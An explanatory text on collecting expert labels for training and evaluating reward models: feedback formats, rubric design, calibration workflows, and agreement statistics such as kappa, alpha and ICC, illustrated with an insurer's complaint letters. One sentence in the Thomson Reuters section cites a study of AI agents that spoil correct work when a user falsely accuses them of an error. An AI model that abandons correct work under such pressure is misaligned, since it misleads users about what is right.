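Bridgewater's experts supplied classification labels, which give the right answer, rather than preference pairs. Such labels are easy to convert into pairs. If the experts labelled an article "irrelevant", that label becomes the chosen output in two pairs, each with one of the other two labels as the rejected output. The original label doesn't rank the two wrong answers, however. There is also little reason to convert labels when an answer is simply right or wrong, since training can reward the right answer directly.

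There is no single right way to write the insurer's letters, but an expert can still accept or reject each one. Doctors did this for *MedGo* (2024), a Chinese medical model, marking about 10,000 of its answers as acceptable or unacceptable for use in DPO. With these labels, a pair needs an acceptable and an unacceptable answer to the same question. If the insurer's lawyer accepts two letters, they can't form a pair, even if one is much clearer. She would have to compare them directly for the model to learn to prefer the clearer one.

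### Physicians' preferences in ProMedical

*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a project in which ten licensed physicians, each with at least five years of practice, compared answers directly. They worked through 795 items, each containing a medical question, two candidate answers and a list of detailed criteria for that question. Two physicians judged each item independently, and a third, senior physician settled disagreements. Agreement was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.88 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect).

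The criteria fall into three groups, which apply in strict order. The answer with fewer safety violations wins. If the two are equal on safety, the one with the higher weighted score for accuracy and completeness wins. Extras such as empathy count only if the answers are still tied. In one example, a man asks about his pregnant wife's test results after an earlier loss. One answer is very comforting but loses solely because it includes a claim of "15+ years" of experience reading such reports, which no AI model has. The insurer could treat its ban on promises the same way, so that warmth could not make up for a breach.

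Geng and colleagues used these physicians' labels for testing, not training. To label about 50,000 training pairs, they had one language model write criteria, which medical professionals corrected in batches of 500. A second model then judged the answers against the criteria, and its judgements matched the experts' 93.2% of the time. They trained a reward model on the labelled pairs and used it to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model. On the physicians' items, Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy improved by 22.3% and its safety compliance by 21.7%.

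The gains are therefore stronger evidence for expert-corrected criteria applied by models at scale than for expert preference labels as training data. The same procedure produced the criteria for both training and testing, which probably inflates the gains. However, the model also beat the alternatives on HealthBench, including one trained with the rubric method of Gunjal and colleagues. Keeping the criteria separate also seems to matter. When the researchers merged everything into a single reward, safety compliance was 81.5% instead of 90.3%, while accuracy and completeness hardly changed.

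### Do expert labels train better models?

The cleanest test would be to have experts and crowdworkers label the same pairs, then train one reward model on each set of labels. Such published comparisons are very scarce. Among preference datasets, Nvidia's comes closest. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on pairs from general labellers and from science specialists. The general labellers' model scored 77.1% on one benchmark and 69.7% on another, while the specialists' model scored 78.4% and 68.9%. The specialists' set was only about a quarter as large, which might suggest that each of their labels was more useful. But the two groups labelled different questions, so the comparison can't establish this.

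Comparisons on the same task exist mostly for older and simpler work, such as extracting facts from text, and their results conflict. In the study of product reviews, the same small language model performed significantly worse when fine-tuned on either vendor's labels than on the experts'. *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017) found no advantage for expert labels when it trained a model to recognise sentences that link a cause to a medical condition. Crowd labels gave an F1 score of 0.642 and expert labels 0.638, where F1 combines the share of the model's finds that are correct with the share of correct cases it finds. This is effectively a tie, because the 0.642 comes from the cut-off for combining workers' answers that suited the crowd-trained model best. A second comparison favoured the crowd by 0.854 to 0.832.

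Task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) notes that in some of the work that found crowds and experts equivalent, 300 examples were enough to train a very accurate classifier. The paper's own task, extracting information from biomedical texts, was harder, and about 5,000 examples still left the system far from perfect.

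The value of adding crowd labels also depends on how many expert labels are available. *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation* (2021) trained models to recognise names in text. Adding crowd labels helped when only 1% or 5% of the expert labels were available. With 25% or more, pooling the two did worse than using the expert labels alone, although crowd labels still helped somewhat when the method modelled individual crowdworkers.

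None of these tasks involved an organisation's private rule. A careful worker could in principle find the answer to each in the text, but could not learn of the insurer's ban that way. These results therefore probably understate the advantage of in-house experts on matters specific to the organisation. They give the insurer little reason to pay experts to judge clarity or tone.

### Narrow specialties and scarce hours

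Expertise is specific to a subject, so a single example may need several experts. The burst-pipe complaint might need a surveyor to say whether the kitchen can be dried out, a lawyer to check the ombudsman's deadline and a complaints handler who knows how the insurer talks to customers. Outside their own subjects, each of them is closer to a well-educated crowdworker, though they may be more confident in their answers. Hiring three lawyers doesn't replace the surveyor, because their majority vote about damp plaster would be worth very little.

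Medical projects often can't match every item to a specialist. The 795 items in *ProMedical* span 26 specialties, from internal medicine to nuclear medicine, and its ten physicians can't include a specialist in each. For *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three general practitioners compare answers about medical images covering 13 organ systems and eight clinical departments. As a check, *Med-RewardBench* reports that at least two of the three agreed on every answer in a sample of uncertain cases, but this is bound to happen with three people and two options. The practitioners were unanimous on most of the criteria, though they may still have missed something that a radiologist would see.

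In-house experts are scarcer still, because the insurer can't quickly add more. A newly hired lawyer needs time to learn how the company treats phrases like "we will put this right", and the handlers who could teach her also have complaints to answer. Careful comparison is also slow. At roughly half an hour per item in *ProMedical*, reading all 795 items once would take about 400 hours.

Organisations therefore ration their experts' time. Thomson Reuters, which trained a model for legal, tax and journalistic work, directed its experts towards subjects that its existing data covered thinly (Chen, Parker and colleagues, *Thomson*, 2026). *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used disagreement between language models to decide which parts of a labelling guide two experts should help revise. In one version, each expert labelled only 60 utterances and gave reasons. But testing the results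 still required 4,032 expert labels, so a company that sets aside expert time only for training labels may not have enough left to check whether those labels worked.

Choosing cases by disagreement has another drawback. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between subject-matter experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts on which language models disagreed. If the insurer sends its experts only the disputed letters, the experts will often disagree too, so one expert's verdict will not be enough.

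## How expert judgement is elicited

A complaints handler with twenty minutes for the burst-pipe letters could mark reply B as better and move on to the next pair. Or she could point to the promise in reply A, explain why it breaks the rule and rewrite the sentence. The insurer has to decide beforehand which it wants, because nobody can work out her reasons later if she only marked the better reply.

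### What to ask an expert for

| Format | What it captures | Work for the expert | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good one letter is on a fixed scale | Reads one letter | Target score for a reward model, or pairs made from unequal ratings |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two letters is better | Reads two letters | One preference pair |
| Ranking | The order of several letters | Reads all of them and compares close rivals | Up to six pairs from four letters |
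| Yes-or-no criteria | Which requirements a letter meets | Quick per letter, but somebody must first write the rubric | Weighted score as a reward, or pairs made from unequal scores |
| Written critique | What is wrong and how much it matters | Some minutes of writing | Material for criteria or for a corrected letter |
| Rewritten answer | What a good letter looks like | Usually the slowest | Example for supervised fine-tuning, or a pair with the original draft |

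*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), a paper on finding the best items with few judgements, notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons. A reward model can learn from them directly. Developers rescale each rating to a number a between 0 and 1 and minimise

loss = ( σ( r(x, y) ) − a )²

so that the model learns to predict the rating itself.

Ranking four letters yields six pairs from one reading, but each letter appears in three of those pairs. If the handler overlooks a promise in one letter, she may get three labels wrong.

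A critique explains the most about each letter, but neither the reward model's loss nor DPO can directly use a sentence such as "this promises payment too early". Someone has to turn the critique into a criterion or use it to correct the letter. An expert who rewrites the letter makes the correction immediately. A light edit is usually better than a fresh letter, which would differ from the model's draft in style throughout.

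Projects seldom report how long each format takes. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), five master's students in law spent 560 hours checking pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. That is about 25 minutes for each of the 1,331 pairs that the researchers kept, even though the students already had rubrics. Most of that time presumably went on reading, so asking the students for a short explanation as well would add little to it.

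### When formats disagree

An answer rated 6 should beat an answer rated 4 in a direct comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences*, using 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose between two answers or called them equal. The ratings and the choices gave different results for 59% of the pairs. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, and in 14% the two formats produced opposite winners.

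Different workers used each format, so some of the conflict in this result is ordinary disagreement between people, though people often cite the result as if the same workers had contradicted themselves. The workers' explanations suggest that the format also mattered. In one case, those comparing two answers chose the denser one because the other was dull, while those rating the dense answer on its own marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

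The evaluation format also changed which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results, the model trained on choices gained 11.2 percentage points over the baseline and the one trained on ratings gained 5.3. When people rated the results, the model trained on choices gained 4.3 points and the one trained on ratings gained 5. An organisation that tests in only one format may therefore mistake an effect of the format for a difference in quality.

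In a later experiment, reported in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same 15 experts both rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. They agreed with each other more when comparing. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. Part of it may arise because a five-point scale forces many of the 50 paintings of each kind to share a score. Kendall's W measures agreement between experts, so it doesn't show whether one expert's ratings match her own choices.

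One reason to expect comparisons to work better than ratings is that people use scales differently, so one expert's 3 is another's 4. Comparisons avoid this problem but require many more judgements. Each expert gave 250 ratings and made 3,060 comparisons, although comparisons kept their advantage when the researchers evened out the numbers.

Comparisons also can't show whether the winner is any good. Zhao and colleagues solved this by using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points. They calculated a relative quality q for every painting from the comparisons and converted it to the five-point scale with

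score = 1 + 4 · σ( a·q + b )

choosing a and b so that the fixed points came out near their agreed ratings. Two different ways of estimating q then gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, against 0.28 without the fixed points. The insurer could do something simpler. It could have handlers choose between two letters and also say of each whether they would send it. The extra question would expose pairs in which both letters promise payment.

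If an expert gives both an overall choice and detailed marks, the order in which they give them matters. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares synthetic speech in Indian languages, had listeners choose between two recordings before they saw six detailed criteria. The software locked the first choice, so listeners couldn't change it to match their later marks. The insurer can also use this order to check its rubric. If a handler chooses one letter and then marks it lower on every criterion, the rubric probably omits something that affected the choice.

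### Drawing out tacit knowledge

The missing knowledge is often tacit, meaning that experts use it but find it hard to put into words. Bridgewater's investors had this trouble with news articles, and the insurer's handlers will have it with letters.

In a think-aloud session, an expert says what she is thinking while she judges a real case, and someone records it. A handler judging a letter might pause at "we will put this right" and say that a customer once held the company to those words. She would probably not have mentioned this if asked what makes a good letter in general. However, very practised judgements can be so quick that the expert has nothing to report.

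Contrasting cases can help an expert explain her judgements. The interviewer shows her two similar cases that she decided differently, or two letters that differ in one phrase, and asks what made the difference. This is easier to answer than an abstract question because the two examples are alike in most respects, which leaves fewer possible reasons. For example, she might accept "we will put this right" in one letter and reject it in another, then notice on rereading that the phrase refers to missed phone calls in the first and to the kitchen in the second.

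The interviewer can also ask what would change the expert's verdict. "If the assessor had already been, I'd send it" shows that the ban depends on the date. "If it said we'd look into it, I'd send it" shows which wording she would accept. The second answer also supplies a preference pair, since the changed letter and the original differ only in the phrase that matters.

All three methods depend on what experts can put into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried instead to learn from what experts do. They gave GPT-4o conversations in which a pupil makes a maths mistake, together with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's, and had it write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. They compared these steps with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

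The inferred steps led to better replies, both when GPT-4o used them to write to pupils and when novice tutors did, in groups of roughly 90 people. Their main advantage was in capturing how the experts communicated, which a handler might also struggle to describe. However, GPT-4o both wrote the steps and marked how useful, caring and human-sounding the replies were. Cho and colleagues checked its marking against experienced tutors on 40 conversations. The comparison also included only one framework from interviews, and better interviews might have produced a better one.

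The method is cheap enough for the insurer to try on letters by trainees and by experienced handlers. The inferred rules would also include bad habits, so the handlers and their manager should read them and strike out any that don't belong in the standard. Experts probably find it easier to recognise a rule than to produce one.

### Turning knowledge into criteria

Writing a rubric for every complaint would take a long time. *RubricRAG* (2026) confirms the advantage of criteria fitted to each question, but notes that even experts can find writing them tedious and demanding.

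*KWBench* (2026) tests whether models notice the real problem in a piece of office work. Its rubrics draw on each task's documentation, which already records the right answer, the key insight and the common errors. The insight becomes a mandatory criterion, and the errors become things to check for. Several language models draft rubrics from these notes, and the author picks the best criteria. Each criterion is a narrow yes-or-no question, because language models judge whether a reply contains an apology, for example, more accurately than they judge its overall quality.

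The notes seem to make this work. When Huang and colleagues had models write their own rubrics from a legal question alone, accuracy in judging answers rose slightly for some models and fell for others. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 86.9% to 86.0% and Kimi-K2.5 from 80.7% to 71.8%. The researchers suspect that the criteria were too generic. Thomson Reuters had more success when a model extracted criteria from an expert's answer to each question. Chen and colleagues report that experts who audited the results revised about 12% of the criteria and added only 2%. The 2% may understate how many criteria were missing, since readers notice a wrong item more easily than a missing one. Even so, writing one good letter, with a few notes on common mistakes, looks like a better use of a handler's time than writing a rubric from scratch.

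Thomson Reuters also divides each expert answer into required information, which a reply must contain, and helpful information, which a reply may omit without losing marks for completeness. In the insurer's case, the assessor's date is required and advice on drying out the floor is helpful. Experts must therefore decide which information is essential before anyone discusses whether a criterion should have a weight of 3 or 4.

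### The Thomson Reuters workflow

The same report, published in August 2026, has an appendix describing a workflow for getting experts to label consistently. The company uses the workflow to produce gold labels for validating its model judges, rather than preference pairs for training.

Elicitation starts with matching each expert to a narrow specialty, which Chen and colleagues advise doing before fixing the scope of the study. A poor match later leads to extra time spent on calibration or to disagreements that discussion cannot resolve.

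Next comes the guideline. The researchers screen it for eight flaws that Ruan, Wang and Wan identified in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024):

- ambiguous definitions
- unclear rating scales
- edge cases that the guideline doesn't cover
- knowledge that it wrongly assumes labellers have
- instructions too rigid for unusual cases
- unconscious bias
- neglected ethical issues
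- anything else that could mislead a labeller

Of the guidelines examined from major language-processing conferences, 77% had at least one of these flaws. At Thomson Reuters, a language model writes a first draft of the guidelines from the task, the labels and the known edge cases. A person then revises the draft against the list of flaws, especially for bias and ethics, and a model checks for any that remain. This costs far less than finding out later that three lawyers have each interpreted "material" differently.

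Then the experts hold a calibration round, in which they each label the same batch of cases alone before comparing answers and revising the guideline. If they talked first, a confident colleague's opinion could become everyone's label, and nobody would learn that the guideline was unclear. The researchers fill the batch with varied and awkward cases because typical ones would cause too few disagreements. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, states that its pilot round isn't meant to yield usable data.

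One pilot round may not be enough. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test for AI investment advisers, repeats the pilot until agreement is stable. Two people who took no part in developing the guideline then label 10% of the data. The insurer should use the same check, because people who have argued over a guideline may agree because of points they made in the meeting but never wrote down.

In the main round, the experts again label alone. The researchers measure agreement and send only the disputed items back to the experts, a step they call targeted reconciliation. If two experts still disagree, a neutral expert appointed in advance decides, so that the result doesn't depend on who argues longer. The reconciled answer becomes the gold label, and a majority vote can't replace it.

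*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a paper on AI agents that spoil correct work when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake, describes a similar protocol with some useful additions. Each expert quotes the passage that supports her label, the third expert reads both sets of reasons, and the project keeps the original labels alongside the final one. An insurer that kept the original labels could see which of its rules still confuse people.

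The appendix presents the workflow as practical experience and doesn't test it against a simpler one. Like Bridgewater's procedure, the workflow doesn't check undisputed labels, so a bad habit both handlers share would end up in the gold labels. Choosing a neutral expert is also harder when the question is what one organisation wants. An outside lawyer is neutral about "we will put this right" but has no authority to decide whether it meets the insurer's standards. The insurer needs a manager who can decide on its behalf and hasn't already taken a side.

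The whole procedure would be too slow for thousands of training pairs, and it isn't necessary for them because random errors partly average out in training. The insurer could use the procedure to fix the guideline and build a small test set, then have one handler label each training pair.

### Labelling with a rubric

*LEGALREWARDBENCH*, from October 2026, combines rubrics with expert choices. About 30 models answered a set of legal questions that had reference answers. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, based on its reference answer and the requirements of the task. For most tasks, a language model then scored each reply against the rubric from 0 to 100. For the others, simple rules set the score, such as deducting a point for each month by which a predicted prison sentence was wrong.

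The researchers used these scores to pick pairs of replies in which the better one led by at least 10% and ranked in the top half. The law students then judged each pair. They had to compare the replies mainly by the rubric, but a serious professional error could decide between replies that were close on it. They could use a language model to understand a long question but not to analyse the replies, and they could report a faulty criterion. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the student preferred the reply with the higher automatic score.

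One question concerns a company that fails to pay a fine of 70,000 yuan. The rubric requires the reply to mention a written demand, a surcharge of 3% a day capped at the amount of the fine, and an application to the court within three months. The rejected reply is a neat numbered list that describes the written demand more fully than the chosen reply. But it describes the surcharge only as "a specified proportion", while the chosen reply gives the rate and the cap. Without the rubric, a hurried labeller could easily have picked the neat list.

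In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed on 79% of them, or 84% when ties were excluded. Agreement was highest on long writing tasks, at 96%. Those were also the tasks for which students could read the automatic scorer's reasons, and reading them may have caused some of the agreement.

Keeping only pairs on which person and scorer agree produces a clean benchmark, but it would be a poor way to build the insurer's training data. Suppose the handler labels "we will put this right" as a promise and the scorer doesn't. The filter would discard that pair, even though the model could learn something new from it. The insurer should send such pairs to a second handler instead.

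### Looking only for major errors

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, found another way to raise agreement. They hired experts to judge AI answers about images, three to an item. In pilot rounds, some experts flagged doubtful points, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't make it clear. The researchers then told everyone to concentrate on major errors and omissions. An omission could be a true but useless caption that says only that the photo shows a person.

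Unanimous agreement on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. The share of items without disagreement on which of two answers was better rose from 63% to 75%. The researchers revised their instructions over several pilots, so practice and other changes may account for part of the gain. The final version still wrongly defined a "reasoning error" as a full answer with accurate reasoning. The experts evidently guessed the intended meaning, but a screening for ambiguous definitions should have caught the mistake.

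Higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels became more accurate. If everyone ignores small faults, they will agree more even if some of those faults matter. Yasunaga and colleagues also dropped comparisons that ended in a tie or a three-way split. This makes sense for a benchmark of correctness, which needs items with a clear answer.

An organisation's own standard often depends on details that an outsider would call minor. The promise "We will put this right" is neither a factual mistake nor an omission, so an expert told to look for major errors would pass it. Discarding ties and splits could then remove any remaining evidence of the problem. The insurer can still use the method if it decides for itself which errors are major and lists breaches of its ban on promises first. It should also have handlers record small faults separately, since a fault that keeps recurring may deserve its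 own criterion.

### From a vague instruction to a labelled pair

Suppose the insurer begins with this guideline: "Choose the more professional reply. It should reassure the customer without over-promising." Screening shows that the guideline doesn't define "over-promising", that readers need to know the house style to interpret "professional", and that a labeller who finds both replies unacceptable has no way to say so. The guideline also doesn't mention that handlers may promise payment once the assessor has approved the claim.

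The insurer writes a better draft and has three handlers independently label the same twelve difficult letters, quoting the phrase that decided each case. All three reject "we will pay for the kitchen". They disagree about "we will put your kitchen right" and "we usually pay for burst pipes". In the discussion, one handler says that a customer would cancel her own builder after reading either sentence. When asked what would change her mind, she says she would allow "we will put this right" if it referred to the missed calls. The manager rules that a promise is any statement that would lead a customer to expect a particular outcome before the assessor reports. The insurer adds this definition to the guideline, with the letters as examples.

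The earlier rubric weighted the ban at 6, the date of the next step at 3 and warmth at 1. The handlers now add two criteria and apply the longer list to two new letters. Letter C is warm and thorough but contains the sentence about putting the kitchen right, while Letter D is brief and cold.

| Criterion | Weight | Letter C | Letter D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise before the assessor reports | 6 | No | Yes |
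| Date for the next step | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Ombudsman's deadline and when it starts | 3 | Yes | No |
| Apology for the missed calls | 2 | Yes | No |
| Warm tone | 1 | Yes | No |
| Score | 15 | 9/15 = 0.6 | 9/15 = 0.6 |

The letters tie, although every handler would refuse to send C. The ban used to carry 6 points out of 10, more than all the other criteria combined. It now carries 6 out of 15, and each new criterion would reduce its share further. The insurer could keep raising its weight, but it is safer to apply the ban first, as *ProMedical* does with safety, and use the other criteria only when letters tie on the ban.

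Under this rule D beats C, so the insurer has a correctly labelled pair, but not a very good one. D also lacks the apology and the ombudsman's deadline, and a model trained on many such pairs might learn to leave them out. So a handler changes one sentence in C from "We will put your kitchen right" to "The assessor will check on Tuesday what your policy covers, and I will ring you on Wednesday." The insurer adds the corrected letter to the data as chosen and the original C as rejected. The corrected letter can also serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning.

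## How much experts agree, and why they differ

The insurer's three handlers disagreed about whether "we will put your kitchen right" was a promise until their manager defined the term. To test the definition, the insurer can have them label a new batch of letters separately and measure how often they agree, though a simple percentage can be misleading.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two handlers each decide which of 100 letters to approve. Both approve 70 and both reject 10, and each rejects another 10 that the other approves. Their percentage agreement is 80%, which sounds good. But two people who each approved 80% of letters at random would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68% by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

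κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for agreement worse than chance. The low value here points to a real problem, because when one handler rejects a letter, the other rejects it only half the time. The rejected letters are the ones the ban on promises is meant to catch.

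If each handler had approved half the letters, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Preference pairs are usually closer to this case, because shuffling the replies makes each side about equally likely to win. Chance agreement is then about 50%, so the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would give a kappa of about 0.45.

Percentage agreement is good enough for a first look. Kappa suits two labellers who sort the same items into categories. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, and Fleiss' kappa handles more than two labellers. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, James (2026) warns that kappa becomes unstable when one answer dominates, and lists Gwet's AC1 as less sensitive to this. For the 100 letters, AC1 is 0.71, nearly twice the kappa. The insurer should therefore choose its statistic before it sees the labels.

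Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha works with categories or scales, any number of labellers and missing labels, so it suits a project where each handler sees only some of the letters. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 is good and one below 0.67 is too low to rely on.

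Percentage agreement can be high even when alpha is low. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions, yet alpha was 0.34. If all three had guessed at random among four options, at least two would have matched 62.5% of the time.

For numerical ratings, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

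ICC = V(items) / ( V(items) + V(labellers) + V(rest) )

V stands for variance. V(labellers) is large when some people mark more strictly than others, and V(rest) covers everything else, including slips. This version measures absolute agreement. A second version measures consistency and leaves out V(labellers).

Suppose one handler marks four letters 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter colleague marks them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for consistency is 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them reveals a systematic difference between raters. That difference matters if the insurer trains a reward model directly on ratings, but it disappears in preference pairs, since both handlers rank the letters in the same order.

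### Three psychiatrists

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, used these statistics to test whether expert ratings give a stable training signal. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 invented messages about mental health problems, from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. Three certified psychiatrists held a 90-minute calibration session, then separately rated all 360 answers on eight qualities. The rubric described every level of each five-point scale, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model wrote each answer.

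The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight qualities. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer states the model's limits and points to professional help) to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. The overall ICC was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in ratings came from the answers themselves. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall ICC to 0.525.

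The psychiatrists' disagreement also depended on the topic, and was greatest where a bad answer could be very dangerous. Ratings differed from their mean by an average of 0.602 points where an answer might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 where it risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most contested topics, although the figure for hallucinations is marginally higher.

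Much of the disagreement went in one direction. Rater A gave a higher mark than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. On boundaries, C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Alpha can be negative when one rater marks consistently higher than another, so this doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be strongly negative because their ratings would never match, while two ratings drawn at random from the pool would match about half the time.

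In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and didn't mark it down for missing a chance to do more. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. On boundaries, A required only that the answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

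Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that nobody holds. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4 for boundaries. The average is 3, which in the rubric means a partial disclaimer in a slightly bossy answer, but neither psychiatrist thought the answers fit that description. Averaging also affects who bears the risk of mistakes, since strict disclaimers may drive away people who have no other support, while looser ones may lead users to mistake a chatbot for a therapist. The researchers doubt that longer discussion would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible philosophy and any agreement might be mere conformity.

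The interviews make this account plausible, but the ratings support it less well than the paper suggests. A score of 5 on the rubric means "no foreseeable harm", but the paper treats high scores as signs of greater harm and concludes that C found the answers both more harmful and less helpful. If C followed the rubric, C saw the least harm of the three.

The boundaries scale also mixes two questions. A 2 means the answer has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 means it has a clear statement of the model's role and recommends professional care where needed. An answer that recommends a doctor but has no statement that it came from an AI fits neither description. C may have scored such answers on the disclaimer and A on the recommendation, in which case the rubric caused some of the worst disagreement. Replacing the scale with two yes-or-no questions would show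 how much of the disagreement came from the rubric.

The study also had only three psychiatrists, and the researchers chose them for their different specialties and orientations. Three colleagues from one clinic would probably agree more. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how often they would have contradicted themselves. Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" and ask others to replicate it with more experts.

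The largest gap for preference data is that nobody compared two answers directly. C's strictness might have cancelled out in paired comparisons, as the stricter handler's did. But some disagreement remains even when experts choose between options. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, such as whether to hold a patient involuntarily in a psychiatric emergency. Fleiss' kappa was 0.244, and in 24 of the dilemmas neither option won more than 70% of the votes. Strict marking can't explain this, since nobody gave marks. However, the researchers designed every case to set values such as autonomy and the avoidance of harm against each other, so everyday cases would presumably divide physicians less.

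### Six legal experts

People with legal training agreed much better in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), with an alpha of 0.651, compared with 0.147 for the psychiatrists across all qualities. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented AI systems, and the researchers steered about two thirds of them towards breaking a particular article of the EU AI Act. Six experts, from a law student to qualified attorneys, attended a training session. Three of them then rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with the article, and gave written reasons.

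The legal task was easier to agree on. Its experts judged each excerpt against one article of a written law, and the excerpt contained the facts they had to judge. The psychiatrists had to imagine who would read each answer, and B pointed out that two raters might imagine different people.

The legal experts' excerpts probably also varied more in quality. The legal experts gave 56 ones and 111 fives among 360 scores, while the psychiatrists' average marks for seven of the eight qualities lay between 3.5 and 4.4. Alpha and the ICC both tend to rise when items differ more, even if the labellers are no more careful. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that researchers can raise the ICC by choosing participants who differ more in age. The gap between 0.651 and 0.147 therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how much better the legal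 experts agreed.

Individual strictness mattered here too. Two of the six experts leaned in opposite directions, by −0.917 and +0.600, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them in, which seems right, since dropping people after seeing their labels can make agreement look higher than it is. The experts differed most over the articles on data governance and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their widest split was over risk management in a credit-scoring system, where one expert gave a 1 and two gave 5s. The researchers suggest that the Act's newness contributed, because no court had yet interpreted it.

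Narrower questions can raise agreement further. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers who judged legal reasoning issue by issue reached an alpha of 0.87. The same people can also agree much more on some questions than on others. Chi and colleagues' two counselling raters had a weighted kappa of 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but 0.40 on endorsement, with wide margins of error on both. The insurer should therefore measure agreement separately for promises, tone and legal content, because an overall figure might not show which criterion needs work.

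### Causes and cures

None of these statistics can explain why people disagree, and more training helps with only some of the causes.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Does more training help? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The labeller changes the answer on seeing the same letter again | Somewhat, but repeated labels help more |
| Unclear guideline | Disagreements cluster on one criterion, and labellers explain it differently | Yes, once somebody has rewritten the guideline |
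| Missing context | Labellers want the same fact, and agree once they have it | No, they need the fact |
| Ambiguous item | Labellers accept each other's readings as reasonable | Only if the organisation sets a rule for such cases |
| Different professional philosophies | Each labeller leans the same way on many items, and still does after reading the others' reasons | Rarely, and it may only produce conformity |

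Labellers' slips are common enough to check for before other causes of disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites work in which labellers gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Giving labellers the same item twice shows how often this happens, but not which of two conflicting labels is the slip.

Written reasons can help separate errors from legitimate disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and explained each label. They then judged all the explanations, including their own. The researchers counted a label as legitimate variation if the labeller still stood by at least one explanation for it, and as an error if not. A labeller who confidently defends a misreading would pass this test, so the insurer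 should also have a colleague read the reasons. *EVADE* (2025) examines whether language models can write and check such explanations instead of people.

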